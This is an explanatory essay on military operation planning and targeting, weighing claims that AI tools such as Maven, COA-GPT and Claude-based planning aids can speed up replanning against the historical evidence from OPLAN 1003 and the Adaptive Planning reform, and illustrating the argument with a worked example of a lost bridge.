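# Fixed military plans and AI-assisted replanning: the speed argument and the risks of adaptive targeting

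## How war plans and target lists are made

In military planning, a commander and a staff of officers decide how to use forces to reach a goal set by political leaders. For the gravest possibilities, such as the invasion of an ally, headquarters plan years ahead and write an operation plan (OPLAN), a complete plan that details even the order in which units move and the fuel they will need. An OPLAN is normally a fixed plan, meaning that planners set its assumptions and main choices when they write it and change them only by formal revision. Critics call such plans static.

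Since the late 2010s, the United States and some of its allies have used artificial intelligence in this work, first to find targets and more recently to help with planning as well. Advocates say the software can read far more data than a staff can and draft options in seconds, which they expect will let commanders revise a plan as the enemy moves. Critics answer that working faster does not mean judging well, and that faster targeting, which is harder for people to inspect, will kill people by mistake. Both sides use terms from doctrine, the official manuals on how forces plan and fight.

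### The levels of war

Western officers divide war into three levels. Strategy concerns what a war is for and what a country will commit to it, which political leaders decide with their most senior commanders. Tactics concern single fights, such as a battalion taking a hill or a ship shooting down a missile. The operational level lies between the two. A commander at this level arranges many battles, movements and supply runs across a region, over weeks or months, so that together they serve the strategic aim.

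The argument over AI planning centres on this middle level because the large written plans are made there. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the planning of operations* (2019) focuses on the operational level, though it has some use at the other two. According to the National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a study of how to simulate military decisions, small units plan in minutes to hours and rely on experience of similar situations, while higher headquarters may spend weeks to months on analysis. A plan that takes months to make rests on many assumptions, and the enemy has time to upset them.

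Not everyone accepts that the middle level exists. Western doctrine adopted it only in the 1980s, and the Australian Army Research Centre notes that critics see it as more an institutional belief than an established truth. The headquarters that write OPLANs still organise their work around it.

### From guidance to orders

US headquarters that command more than one service follow the Joint Planning Process, which has seven steps. Suppose, for example, that planners fear an enemy army will seize a port in an allied country, and they want a plan for reopening it.

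1. Planning initiation. The president, the defence secretary or a senior commander issues guidance: what the force must achieve, by when and within which limits. Here it might be to reopen the port within sixty days without striking the enemy's home territory.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the guidance demands and what forces it has. Where a fact is missing and planning cannot go on without it, the staff writes down an assumption, for example that a neighbouring country will open its airfields. Intelligence officers meanwhile describe the ground, the weather and the enemy's likely behaviour.
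3. Course of action development. The staff sketches several courses of action (COAs), each of them one candidate way of carrying out the mission. One COA might land troops from the sea west of the port. Another might cut off the garrison's supplies and wait.
4. COA analysis and wargaming. Officers play each COA against the enemy's likely moves, often on a map or in discussion, and note where it breaks down.
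5. COA comparison. The staff scores the COAs against criteria such as speed and expected casualties.
6. COA approval. The commander picks one, alters it or sends the staff back to try again.
7. Plan or order development. The staff writes out the chosen COA in full, then either files it as a plan or issues it as an order.

The Army's wargame, as the National Research Council describes it, covers only an action, the enemy's reaction and a counteraction. In a 1993 review of hundreds of reports on battlefield decisions, which the Council drew on, Fallesen found that staffs often skipped the wargame or played it superficially, and often failed to produce several distinct options. When they did produce three courses of action, people sometimes called them "the 'best', the 'look-alike', and the 'throw-away.'" Fallesen did not think this necessarily bad, since experienced planners tend to choose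 the first option that looks workable and search further only if it fails.

That evidence is old and comes only from the Army. It still matters for judging AI tools, because the fair comparison is with what staffs actually do, which may fall well short of what the manual prescribes.

### Branches, sequels and decision points

Planners prepare for some of the ways in which events may depart from the chosen course of action. A branch is a prepared alternative for such a case. For example, the port plan might have a branch in which aircraft fly from carriers if the neighbouring country keeps its airfields shut. A sequel is a prepared next operation, such as a push inland once the port is open. A careful staff also writes a sequel for a failed landing. A decision point marks the time or place at which the commander must choose. The staff ties each decision point to information that somebody has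 to collect, such as whether the enemy's reserve division has left its barracks.

The synchronization matrix, a table of who does what when, holds these pieces together. A much shortened one for the port might look like this:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy (expected) | Garrison holds port | Reserve division moves to coast | Reserve counterattacks |
| Air forces | Strike coastal radars | Strike bridges on the reserve's route | Support troops ashore |
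| Land forces | Sail towards the coast | Land west of the port | Advance on the port |
| Supply | Fuel ships follow | Unload on the beach | Move fuel forward |
| Decision point | Are the airfields open? | Has the reserve moved? | Push on, or hold the beach? |

A war plan resembles a flow chart, with boxes for actions and a fork at each decision point. The forks give a fixed plan some flexibility, but only for events the planners foresaw, since they write the branches along with the rest of the plan and with much the same knowledge. Fallesen found that planners often left out contingency plans for dealing with deviations.

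During an operation, someone also has to notice when the plan is failing and make a new one under pressure. The National Research Council considered this a key to success in battle, but found it unclear whether Army doctrine in the 1990s covered monitoring and replanning as well as it covered planning beforehand. Much of the hope for AI-assisted replanning is that it will help with these two tasks.

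### Contingency planning and crisis planning

*All According to Plan* (Hammond, Dean and Delts, 2025) describes how the US system combines contingency planning, done before an emergency, with crisis planning, done in response to one. In contingency planning, a combatant command, the headquarters that directs US forces in a region or for a worldwide function, works through the full structured process. The most complex results become operation plans (OPLANs), which take about two to three years each. When the conditions described in an OPLAN arise, crisis planning staffs break it down into operations orders, which tell each subordinate unit its part, and the commander quickly chooses the course of action (COA) that best fits current information.

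Hammond and colleagues, who work on digital planning tools for the US Army, regard contingency planning and crisis planning as complementary. Contingency plans get troops and equipment ready, and crisis planning adapts those plans when circumstances go beyond their assumptions. They also report that planning teams now give most of their time and attention to crises, leaving less for the long-term plans that crisis teams will later need.

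### How targets get onto a list

A plan for an operation includes targets, which US staffs choose through the joint targeting cycle. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the cycle into six phases. Staffs start from the commander's objectives, develop and rank possible targets, and then work out which weapons could achieve the effect they want. In the fourth phase the commander decides and assigns forces. Units then plan and carry out the missions, and the staff assesses the results.

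Staffs also keep a no-strike list of places and things that forces must not attack, such as hospitals. NATO's targeting manual, *AJP-3.9* (2016), cautions that something may be on the list for policy reasons alone, so striking it may violate orders but still be legal.

Some targets allow more time for this work than others. The 2007 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60*, the US manual on joint targeting, replaced the categories of "planned" and "immediate" targeting with "deliberate" and "dynamic". Deliberate targeting means choosing and checking targets before an operation, on a planned schedule. A railway bridge on the enemy's supply route, for example, will not move, so analysts can study it for weeks, find out who else uses it and choose an hour to strike when few people cross.

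Dynamic targeting means striking targets that forces find, or that change, too late for the planned schedule. A typical example is a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel and will be gone in twenty minutes. The line between planned and dynamic targets is blurry. Planned targets include "on-call" ones, which crews stand ready to hit on request, and dynamic targets include objects that the staff knew about but had not planned to strike, as well as complete surprises.

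The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For dynamic targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) breaks it into find, fix, track, target and engage, with assessment to follow. In the launcher's case:

- Find: a drone's camera picks up a vehicle that might be a launcher.
- Fix: analysts pin down where it is and work out what it is.
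- Track: the drone keeps it in view as it drives.
- Target: the staff picks a weapon, checks for civilians and for the no-strike list, and obtains approval.
- Engage: an aircraft fires.
- Assess: analysts look at the wreck and judge whether to strike again.

NATO adds an "exploit" step before assessment. Italy's reservation to the NATO manual places positive identification, the confirmation that an object is the intended target, in the execution phase only for dynamic targeting, where it happens during the fix step. Somebody can confirm a bridge's identity weeks before any aircraft takes off, but the same check on the launcher has to fit into the minutes between a blurred first sighting and a missile launch.

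Adaptive targeting means continually revising, with AI help, which targets to strike, in what order and with what weapon. It is not one of the categories in the US manual. Suppose a strike on one bridge leaves the enemy's trucks queuing at a fuel depot. Within the hour, software might move the depot to the top of the list, remove a second bridge that no longer matters and reassign the missile meant for that bridge. It might then revise the list again after the next strike. This blurs the older distinction between deliberate and dynamic targeting, because a target that was put on a deliberate list after weeks of checking can be attacked at a time and with a weapon that nobody checked.

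Much of the case for working this way goes back to the OODA loop, US Air Force officer John Boyd's description of decision-making as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the popular version, the side that completes the loop faster wins, but Boyd's critics and some of his admirers dispute that reading.

### Decision-support systems and Maven

Most of the AI in this dispute is in decision-support systems, software that gathers data and proposes or ranks options but leaves the decision to a person. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The same image-recognition program could be used in both. In a decision-support system, it draws a box around a vehicle on an officer's screen and nothing happens until the officer acts, while an autonomous weapon can fire based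 on that identification alone. How much this difference matters depends on whether the officer has the time and information to question the identification.

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled command and targeting platform, is the most important example. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in April 2017 under Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, to apply machine learning to drone footage. Analysts were searching video frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment. Google was the first contractor. In 2018, according to a Newsmax explainer, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a protest letter, several engineers resigned, and the company let the contract lapse. Palantir, a data-analysis company with long ties to US intelligence, took over and turned the experiment into a full command platform, which the government owns and Palantir develops.

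Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) summarises Palantir's public demonstrations, which show a platform that combines more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data. Image-recognition algorithms trained on millions of labelled pictures outline possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. Another tool, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", proposes which aircraft or launcher, and which munition, to use against each target.

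Maven gives a commander a set of options, and the commander decides whether to approve a strike. In a Pentagon demonstration described by Newsmax, an official turned an observed threat into a targeting task, and the software compared the available weapons and presented the choices. Such demonstrations show what Maven can propose, but not how often its proposals are right. Users can also question the system in ordinary language through a large language model. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, that model was Anthropic's Claude, though the Pentagon was already preparing to replace it after a dispute over Anthropic's demand that the military not use it for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens.

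Use of Maven grew fast in 2026. In March Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the department to make it a program of record by the end of September. That status brings a protected line in the budget. On 22 September James Mazol, a senior research official at the Pentagon, said Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A month later the Marine Corps announced it had opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves. Before that, only specified Marine units had access, and only on one secret network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO has had its own version since 2025.

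The total number of Maven users is a weaker measure of its role in targeting than it seems, because the system has other uses. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists supply, readiness and budget data among its newer uses, along with modelling and simulation, which bring it closer to planning itself. Some 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit. The Corps has also moved its situation reports, the routine updates units send to headquarters, into a Maven application, so Marines who file them are presumably counted as users.

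## The case that fixed plans are too slow

Much of the demand for AI in war planning starts from the complaint that existing plans are out of date. The bluntest version appears in DefenseScoop's *The future of war arrived. We aren’t ready* (2026), where a former Chief of Naval Research who spent 37 years in the US Navy says that every operational plan in every military headquarters in the world is obsolete. In this account, most plans fit the world of five to ten years ago. Planners built them around ships, aircraft and vehicles that the services have owned for decades, and assumed timelines and supply chains that cheap drones have since disrupted. In Ukraine the kill chain has shrunk from days to minutes, while some institutions still use 72-hour targeting cycles. Officers have little reason to point this out, because calling a plan obsolete doesn't get them promoted.

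The plans are secret, so outsiders cannot check how many are out of date. The former research chief now works with companies that build autonomous systems and AI decision tools. Much of the complaint is also about the plans' content, which faster planning would not fix. A staff that added drones and AI but kept its old assumptions would quickly produce a new plan that this critic would still object to.

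Other critics object to how plans are made. Monk, an Air Force colonel and former planner at US Special Operations Command, called joint planning "linear and mechanistic" in an Air War College paper and traced it to industrial-age warfare. Hurley and Greene (2025), in *Adopting a Data-Centric Mindset for Operational Planning*, criticize the tools staffs use. Mission analysis alone has 18 substeps. Staffs gather the facts for it in slides and spreadsheets that they email to one another, so commanders make decisions using outdated information.

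The critics' favourite example predates all of these articles and concerns a plan that the United States had prepared in advance and actually used.

### OPLAN 1003

On 26 November 2001, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld flew to Tampa, where General Tommy Franks, the head of US Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, briefed him on OPLAN 1003, the existing plan for war with Iraq. Klein, a war planner on the Joint Staff, described the plan in 2007 as essentially a replay of Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The United States would spend months shipping supplies to the region and then invade with 500,000 troops. Battle and Blanton's *Top Secret Polo Step*, a 2007 collection of declassified Central Command slides, puts the force at more than 380,000. Central Command had last fully reviewed the plan in 1996 and updated it in 1998.

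Rumsfeld objected that the plan's assumptions were badly out of date and did not reflect current intelligence. Franks similarly complained that the plan did not account for where US troops now were, better precision-guided weapons, or the lessons emerging from the war in Afghanistan. Iraq's army was also far weaker than in 1991, because sanctions had kept it from replacing lost equipment.

The plan's purpose had also changed. Klein's summary chart lists OPLAN 1003 as a defensive option, but Rumsfeld was now ordering Franks to plan for the "decapitation" of the Iraqi government and its replacement with a provisional one, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2010). Routine updates would hardly have turned a defensive plan into one for replacing the government.

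On 4 December Rumsfeld asked for alternatives. He wanted to know how Franks would carry out the plan at short notice, how soon enough forces could arrive, and what would change if the president accepted more risk. OPLAN 1003 contained a single option, but a complete rewrite would take months, so the existing plan was all Franks had if the president wanted war at once.

The invasion began on 20 March 2003, just under sixteen months after the Tampa meeting. Hammond and colleagues say it took sixteen months to update and execute the plan. A major reason, they say, was that planners kept their plans in a disorganised collection of Microsoft Office and PDF files, which made it slow to move the details into the systems that fighting units use.

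The dates in Battle and Blanton's chronology suggest that files were not the main problem. Franks briefed President Bush on the outline of a new plan, with 275,000 troops, on 28 December 2001, about a month after the first meeting. By 1 February 2002 this had become a plan called Generated Start. Rumsfeld pressed for fewer troops and a quicker start, so Franks's staff developed Running Start, in which air strikes would open the war while ground forces were still arriving. By August there was also a plan called Hybrid, which combined the two. In December Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the land forces, argued for a larger invading force under a plan called Cobra II, and Rumsfeld in effect agreed. Cobra II was closer to Generated Start than to Running Start or Hybrid.

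Planners therefore had a plan close to the final one in under ten weeks, and they spent much of the rest of 2002 on alternatives to it. Some of that work was prudent, since Iraq might have acted first. Diplomacy at the United Nations took more months, which the forces used to prepare. Faster drafting would have given Rumsfeld each alternative sooner, but he would still have had to choose among them.

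Kevin Benson became the chief planner for the land forces in 2002. In the Modern War Institute's *Fighting the CENTCOM OIF Campaign Plan*, he recalls asking who was planning for what would happen after the army reached Baghdad. Nobody was. The team was busy answering a note from Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy: "We have a brigade on the ground. Why can't we go now?"

That gap probably did more harm than anything outdated in the 1998 text. In the August 2002 slides, planners assumed that a credible provisional government would exist by the day of the invasion and that only 5,000 US troops would remain in Iraq by December 2006. Both assumptions were recent but badly wrong. Critics of fixed plans tend to treat an up-to-date plan as a sound one, and the Iraq plan fits that view poorly.

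### Adaptive Planning and the living plan

The Defense Department started work on a new planning system in August 2003, and Rumsfeld signed the Adaptive Planning Roadmap in December 2005. *The Downfall of Adaptive Planning* (Price 2012) quotes the roadmap's list of faults in the old system, which are much like today's complaints. The 24-month cycle was too long. Plans had too few branches and sequels, and planners could not easily get the data they needed. Civilian leaders had no formal way to take part early, so they saw each plan only when it was finished and had a single option to accept or reject.

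The reformers proposed living plans, which planners would keep on a shared network and revise routinely as intelligence, transport, unit readiness or political guidance changed. Software would raise an alert, called a trigger, when something important changed. In the earlier example of the captured port, the planners might have counted on a squadron of transport aircraft that the air force has since sent elsewhere. A trigger would prompt them to check at once whether the landing could still go ahead, instead of discovering the problem in a crisis. They would then refine, adapt, terminate or execute the plan. Top-priority plans would be reviewed at least every six months.

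Planners were also to write branches and sequels with the main plan, rather than leaving them until last as they often had. Klein, whose article borrows heavily from the roadmap, hoped that a plan might eventually become a "menu of options" and that detailed assessments would take days instead of months.

Political guidance would come through in-progress reviews, meetings at which a commander took an unfinished plan to the defence secretary. The new process had four stages (strategic guidance, concept development, plan development and plan assessment) and allowed reviews at each. The early reviews mattered most, because if the secretary and the commander agreed on the mission and the main assumptions at the start, the staff would not work for a year on a plan that the secretary did not want. In March 2008 Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, signed a second roadmap, which Inside Defense reported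 was intended to replace separate contingency and crisis plans altogether.

Price, who had worked as a strategic planner at US Pacific Command, judged in 2012 that the reform had failed by almost any measure. Most of the promised software never appeared, and in 2009 the Pentagon shut down a proven tool for working out which forces to send. The number of planners trained each year fell. A single plan still ran to more than 1,000 pages, and could reach tens of thousands with the supporting plans of lower headquarters. The Pentagon soon relaxed its original goal of cutting the two-year cycle to one year. Hammond and colleagues put the time for a full plan in 2025 at 24 to 36 months, which is at least as long as the cycle Rumsfeld thought intolerable and possibly a year longer.

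The in-progress reviews took hold, but they became too numerous. *Where Rumsfeld Got It Right* (Dunkin, 2017) examines the Pentagon's planning directives from 2008 to 2015. Over one three-year period, the number of plans at the highest level of detail that needed the secretary's review rose by 50 per cent. The number at the next level down, which have a full deployment timetable but only some of the annexes, rose by 267 per cent. Lower-priority plans that went to the under secretary for policy rose by 263 per cent. Dunkin gives no totals because the directives are classified, so the 267 per cent increase could be as small as a rise from three plans to eleven.

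Dunkin's explanation is that civilian leaders kept asking for more options in more detail. A month before each review, a command also had to hold "socialization" sessions and pre-briefs with the Joint Staff and the secretary's office, and then appear before the Joint Chiefs. Staff had to prepare more and more slides, which left them less time for planning. Meanwhile, the secretary chaired fewer and fewer of the reviews. In January 2016 the Pentagon told commanders to continue planning without any reviews.

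Dunkin thought this an overreaction because it returned planners to the system that had produced OPLAN 1003. The article proposes replacing the four reviews of each plan with one, held before the staff develops courses of action, with about ten minutes of briefing, thirty minutes of discussion and at most ten slides. The idea is reasonable, but Dunkin relies on the secretary to stop ambitious staffs from expanding the review as they had expanded the earlier ones.

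### Counting the branches

Even when a review is well run, the plan itself remains a problem. Price calls this the "fallacy of predetermination", a term from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg and his co-authors. Planners have to predict how the world will change, control it, or assume that it will stay the same. Branches are meant to reduce this problem, but their number grows very quickly.

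If an operation has five decision points and the enemy has three possible responses at each, the number of possible paths triples at every point, reaching 3<sup>5</sup> = 243. A staff that wanted to prepare for all of them would have to write 243 complete plans, and writing ten would cover only about 4 per cent. A staff that replans as it goes needs five revisions, because it plans only for the path that occurs. Even if it drafts replies to all three responses before each decision point, it writes only fifteen short drafts.

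This is the best argument for replanning, though the raw count overstates it. Some enemy responses are likelier than others, and planners write the likely ones first. If they guess the enemy's response correctly 70 per cent of the time at each point, and each guess is independent of the others, the figures look like this:

| What the staff writes | Number of paths | Chance that events follow one of them |
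|---|---|---|
| The expected path only | 1 | 17% |
| Also every path with one surprise | 11 | 53% |
| Also every path with two surprises | 51 | 84% |

Eleven of the 243 paths cover slightly more than half of what might happen. That is much better than 4 per cent, but the commander still has no written answer almost half the time.

Paths can also rejoin after a surprise. In the 2003 plan, the Army's V Corps was to force a crossing of the Euphrates near Nasiriyah. Marines then captured bridges east of the city intact, so the corps did not have to force a crossing, and both forces carried on towards Baghdad much as before. If the paths always rejoined like this, the staff would need two branches at each decision point, or ten in all. The full 243 paths arise only when each early surprise changes everything after it. Real operations fall in between, and the worse the surprises, the stronger the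 case for replanning. *On Campaign Plan Phasing* (Maxwell, 2016) quotes the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who was already recommending a plan "that can be easily varied to fit the circumstances met" in 1954.

### Forces, fuel and bases

A staff can change a plan in minutes, but moving ships takes much longer. Suppose fuel takes 20 days to reach the port and the third decision point falls on day 12. Any fuel available that day must have left at least eight days before the operation began, when all 243 paths were still open. If the enemy's response now calls for an armoured drive inland, but the ships brought only enough fuel to hold the beach, the force will have to stay there, however good its software is.

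Central Command faced delays of this kind in 2002. Its Generated Start plan required thirty days' notice and sixty days to deploy, so a staff that could rewrite the plan overnight would still have had to wait for the troops. The 4th Infantry Division was supposed to attack northern Iraq through Turkey, but the Turkish parliament refused it passage, which Stout (2014), in *(W)Archives*, counts as the first major thing to go wrong with the invasion plan. The division had to go through Kuwait instead and entered the war late. Stout's other example is a change that was much easier to make. Ground forces were to move before the air campaign began, but on 19 March intelligence wrongly placed Saddam Hussein at a site called Dora Farms, and US aircraft bombed it before the ground forces moved. Commanders could make this change at short notice because the aircraft were already within reach.

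Commanders also protect themselves by keeping forces in reserve. During the advance on Baghdad, a sandstorm and attacks by irregular fighters on the supply routes forced a pause. The 3rd Infantry Division had already committed all three of its brigades. McKiernan sent in his reserve, which consisted of the headquarters and one brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division, to secure the routes. The 3rd Infantry Division then went on to the capital. He could do this only because the land forces had set the reserve aside before the fighting started.

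This limits how far replanning can replace the long plan. Planners have to decide in advance what to ship, where to store it and which governments to ask for airfields, and those decisions determine which later changes are possible. A living plan might help keep those decisions current, but it would still have to include them.

### Doctrine, approval and data

Defenders of the present system can answer that nobody intends to carry out an OPLAN unchanged, and that doctrine already provides branches, sequels and crisis planning. According to a comparison of US and Australian planning methods published by The Forge, an Australian defence website, the US process is more flexible than it looks. The US manual's diagram shows seven boxes in a row, but the text allows staffs to shorten steps or run them at the same time. The weakness is in how people learn the process, because most students first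 meet it as a checklist, and tired staffs fall back on the chart unless a senior officer tells them otherwise. Without buying any software, the US could copy the Australian manual's approach, which is to draw the feedback loops into the diagram and require every plan to include "reframing triggers", signs that the staff has misread the problem and should start again.

The march to Baghdad supports the defenders, since commanders changed a river crossing, a main line of attack and the tasks of several divisions within days, without AI. The critics have a stronger case on branches. The Pentagon acknowledged in its own roadmap that there were too few, and planners told Dunkin's sources that lack of time was the main reason they didn't write more. AI tools that draft plans might help with this.

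AI tools would help much less with approval. Price describes draft plans coming back from reviewers across the Pentagon with several hundred comments, many about misspelled words and few about how the operation would work. Discussions with the secretary lasted 45 minutes and seldom produced new strategic guidance. According to Gregory Hooker's Washington Institute study of the Iraq planning, competing assumptions among senior policymakers left Central Command short of time. After the invasion, by Dunkin's count, the United States revised its aims in Iraq at least four times in two years, about as long as the old system took to write one plan. Software could draft a plan for each set of aims, but somebody would still have to settle the aims. If options become quick to produce, leaders may ask for more of them, as they did when the reviews multiplied.

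Some of this delay is useful. Elected leaders are supposed to decide whether and how a country goes to war, and explaining to Wolfowitz why one brigade could not take and hold Baghdad was part of the planners' job. None of these sources breaks the 24 to 36 months down into drafting, approval and waiting for guidance, so it is hard to say how much time faster drafting would save. The Iraq chronology suggests that the saving could be a small share of the total for a politically contested war. It may be larger for a routine plan that no senior official is arguing about.

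The remaining delay comes from the files, and ordinary software might remove much of it. McKiernan complained that combatant commanders briefed their plans to Washington in PowerPoint, that headquarters like his then got slides instead of an order, and that nobody wants to plan from slides. Hammond and colleagues propose a single platform that stores each element of a plan as a digital object. If a unit's arrival date changed, a planner would correct it once, and the map, timetable and supply estimate would update automatically. Hurley and Greene would start smaller, with a standard template that lists what data the staff needs, where it is and how often it must be refreshed, and then automate routine reports on personnel and supplies.

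Both pairs of proposals come from interested parties, since Hammond's team runs a planning-software project and Hurley and Greene work for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. Neither group has a motive to play AI down, yet both treat shared data as a prerequisite. That data will be hard to get, because a combatant command can have more than 40 official data sources, many of which its planners cannot open, and secrecy rules make sharing with allies harder still. Hurley and Greene also warn that planners can allow for some errors in the data when they have months, but that late or inaccurate data can be harmful in a crisis such as an evacuation, when they have only days.

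## The case for planning with AI

Advocates expect AI to do much more than keep the map and the timetable consistent once a headquarters has organized its data. They make three claims, about more data, more options and faster adaptation, which are easy to mistake for one another.

The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a March 2026 video message during the war with Iran that AI tools sift "vast amounts of data in seconds" and help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." The claims about data and decisions need separate evidence, because a headquarters could read every drone feed in the region and still have only one plan, or have fifty plans and take longer to choose among them.

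### AI agents in joint planning

*AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (Farnell and Coffey, 2024) made an early case for planning with AI. Farnell and Coffey, who were military fellows at Harvard's Belfer Center, wanted the Pentagon to start experimenting aggressively with AI agents in joint planning. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of tasks towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. They compared agents with chatbots that did one simple task for each prompt.

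The most valuable proposal may be to have AI agents track fuel, munitions and other stocks across a whole region and flag shortages before they occur. In the port example, fuel takes 20 days to arrive, so a warning on day 2 that the force will run out on day 25 would leave time to send a ship.

As the enemy's capabilities and routes of advance change, agents would also help reorder the Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List, the ranked list that all the services in an operation share. This amounts to adaptive targeting, though Farnell and Coffey do not use the term.

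Farnell and Coffey also want agents to play the enemy, because they think planners under stress fall back on the way of fighting they know and forget that the enemy has choices too. An agent could do this in every round of planning, which would improve on the practice in Fallesen's review, where staffs often skipped the wargame. Once the commander had chosen a course of action (COA), agents would write and send out the orders for every lower headquarters. Farnell and Coffey expect this to save hundreds of working hours in each planning cycle, and think sharing guidance instantly would reduce friendly fire.

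Farnell and Coffey report no test of any of this, and some of the claims are much harder to fulfill than others. Turning an approved plan into orders is mostly rewriting, and an officer can check the result against the plan, but nobody can check a forecast of the enemy's next move until the enemy makes it. Farnell and Coffey answer such doubts by arguing that the United States would run a greater risk by coming second to China than by adopting imperfect tools. That is a good reason to experiment, but a weaker reason to rely on the results in a war.

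### How the software revises a plan

Two published designs show how a planning aid might work internally. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a prototype built at the US Army Research Laboratory around GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that is now long out of date. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) sets out a fuller design. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry and Kim at its defence research agency. The three have yet to validate their system in simulations.

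A complete planning aid needs three kinds of technique. Language models turn text into structured instructions and back again. Search and optimisation programs find the best routes, timings and assignments within certain limits, such as the weight a bridge can bear. Simulators run a plan forward to estimate its outcome. Each technique makes up for a weakness in the others. For example, a route-finding program cannot read a radio message reporting that a bridge has gone, and a language model alone can write a fluent order to cross a bridge that no longer exists.

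The work starts with combining the data feeds. In Park and colleagues' design, image-recognition models process pictures and video, language models process speech and written reports, and another type of neural network processes streamed readings. The software then merges the results, so that a drone's sighting of a tank company and an intercepted call from the same company should become one entry on the map instead of two.

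Next the software updates its map of the battlefield. It overlays roads, rivers, high ground and weather, then adds enemy units. Units that somebody has seen appear in solid lines. A generative model uses the enemy's doctrine and the terrain to estimate where the other units probably are, and draws them in dashed lines. If the doctrine puts artillery behind hills, for example, the model looks for a suitable hill. These estimates are useful as long as the enemy follows its doctrine, but an enemy that knows about the software has a reason to put its artillery somewhere else.

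Before the software generates options, a language model extracts the assigned tasks, their purpose and the constraints from the higher headquarters' order. Park and colleagues think this step needs the most precision, because a mistake is likely to produce flawed courses of action (COAs) later. In COA-GPT, an officer supplied the mission and the terrain in plain language, along with a list of every known unit and its position. The prompt also contained extracts from Army doctrine on forms of attack and defence. Within seconds the model returned several COAs, each with a name, a short explanation and one command for every unit. Each command was either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack one particular enemy unit.

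The officer then picked a COA and asked for changes in ordinary language. In the experiments, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments every time to keep the results comparable. The first was a request for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. Once the officer approved the revised COA, the software simulated it several times in a modified version of *StarCraft II*, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river with four bridges and seize an objective on the far side. The plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and 10 points were deducted for each friendly unit lost or driven back over a bridge.

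COA-GPT showed that a language model could turn a mission into playable orders and change them on request, which was new and useful in 2024. But it was a poor test of adaptation, because the enemy in this game did not adapt. Enemy units mostly stayed in fixed positions near the crossings and fired when somebody came within range, and one aviation unit repeatedly flew the same patrol.

Park and colleagues propose a more capable simulated enemy. Their software would generate several enemy courses of action (COAs) from enemy doctrine, choose the most likely and play it against each friendly COA. It would then rank the friendly COAs by their probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and show the staff the phase in which each one gained or lost its advantage. The commander would choose which COA to use.

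NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes demonstrations of Palantir's software with the language model Claude, which run from the first alert to the final step of drafting orders. The system warns an analyst of unusual activity, and the chatbot suggests that the unit involved may be an armoured battalion. The analyst can send a drone for a closer look and ask for options, which might be an air strike, long-range artillery or a ground team. After a commander chooses, the software plots routes for the troops and assigns equipment to jam the enemy's radios. The next sighting can start the process again.

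### A lost bridge

An example with invented figures shows what replanning involves. Suppose the force in the port example has landed, and at 6 a.m. a brigade sets off for the port, 60 kilometres away across a river. At 20 kilometres an hour it should arrive at 9 a.m., fifteen minutes after an air strike on the defenders. The enemy's reserve division cannot get there before 2 p.m. Just as the brigade leaves, a drone photographs the central bridge, whose middle span has fallen into the river.

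An image-recognition program marks the bridge as damaged. A language model reads the engineers' report that they cannot repair it today, and the software deletes the bridge from its map of the road network. A search program then looks for the quickest remaining routes. The route over the northern bridge is 100 kilometres long and would get the brigade to the port at 11 a.m. The southern route is only 80 kilometres, but its bridge cannot carry tanks. The engineers could also lay a floating bridge at the centre, and the brigade would then arrive at 2 p.m.

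An optimisation program now changes the timings. It moves the air strike from 8:45 to 10:45 because the brigade arrives at 11, and a strike at the old time would give the defenders more than two hours to recover. The fuel trucks follow the tanks north because that road is 40 kilometres longer than the original one.

Next, a simulator tests each option against two enemy replies. The reserve division may drive straight for the port, or it may send troops to block the northern bridge. Suppose the software gives the first reply a 60 per cent chance and the second 40 per cent.

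| Option | Success if the reserve drives for the port | Success if it blocks the northern bridge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brigade goes north, attacks at 11 a.m. | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Tanks go north, light vehicles south, attack at 11 a.m. | 70% | 55% | 64% |
| Floating bridge, attack at 2 p.m. | 35% | 50% | 41% |

The overall figure for the first option is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60, and the figures for the other options are calculated the same way. The divided attack now ranks first, although there was no reason to divide the brigade while the central bridge stood.

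The lead is only four points, however, and it depends on the 40 per cent chance that the enemy blocks the northern bridge. If that chance is below about 29 per cent, sending the whole brigade north is better. An officer who has studied the enemy commander may well have a view on the number, and should be able to change it and see how the ranking changes.

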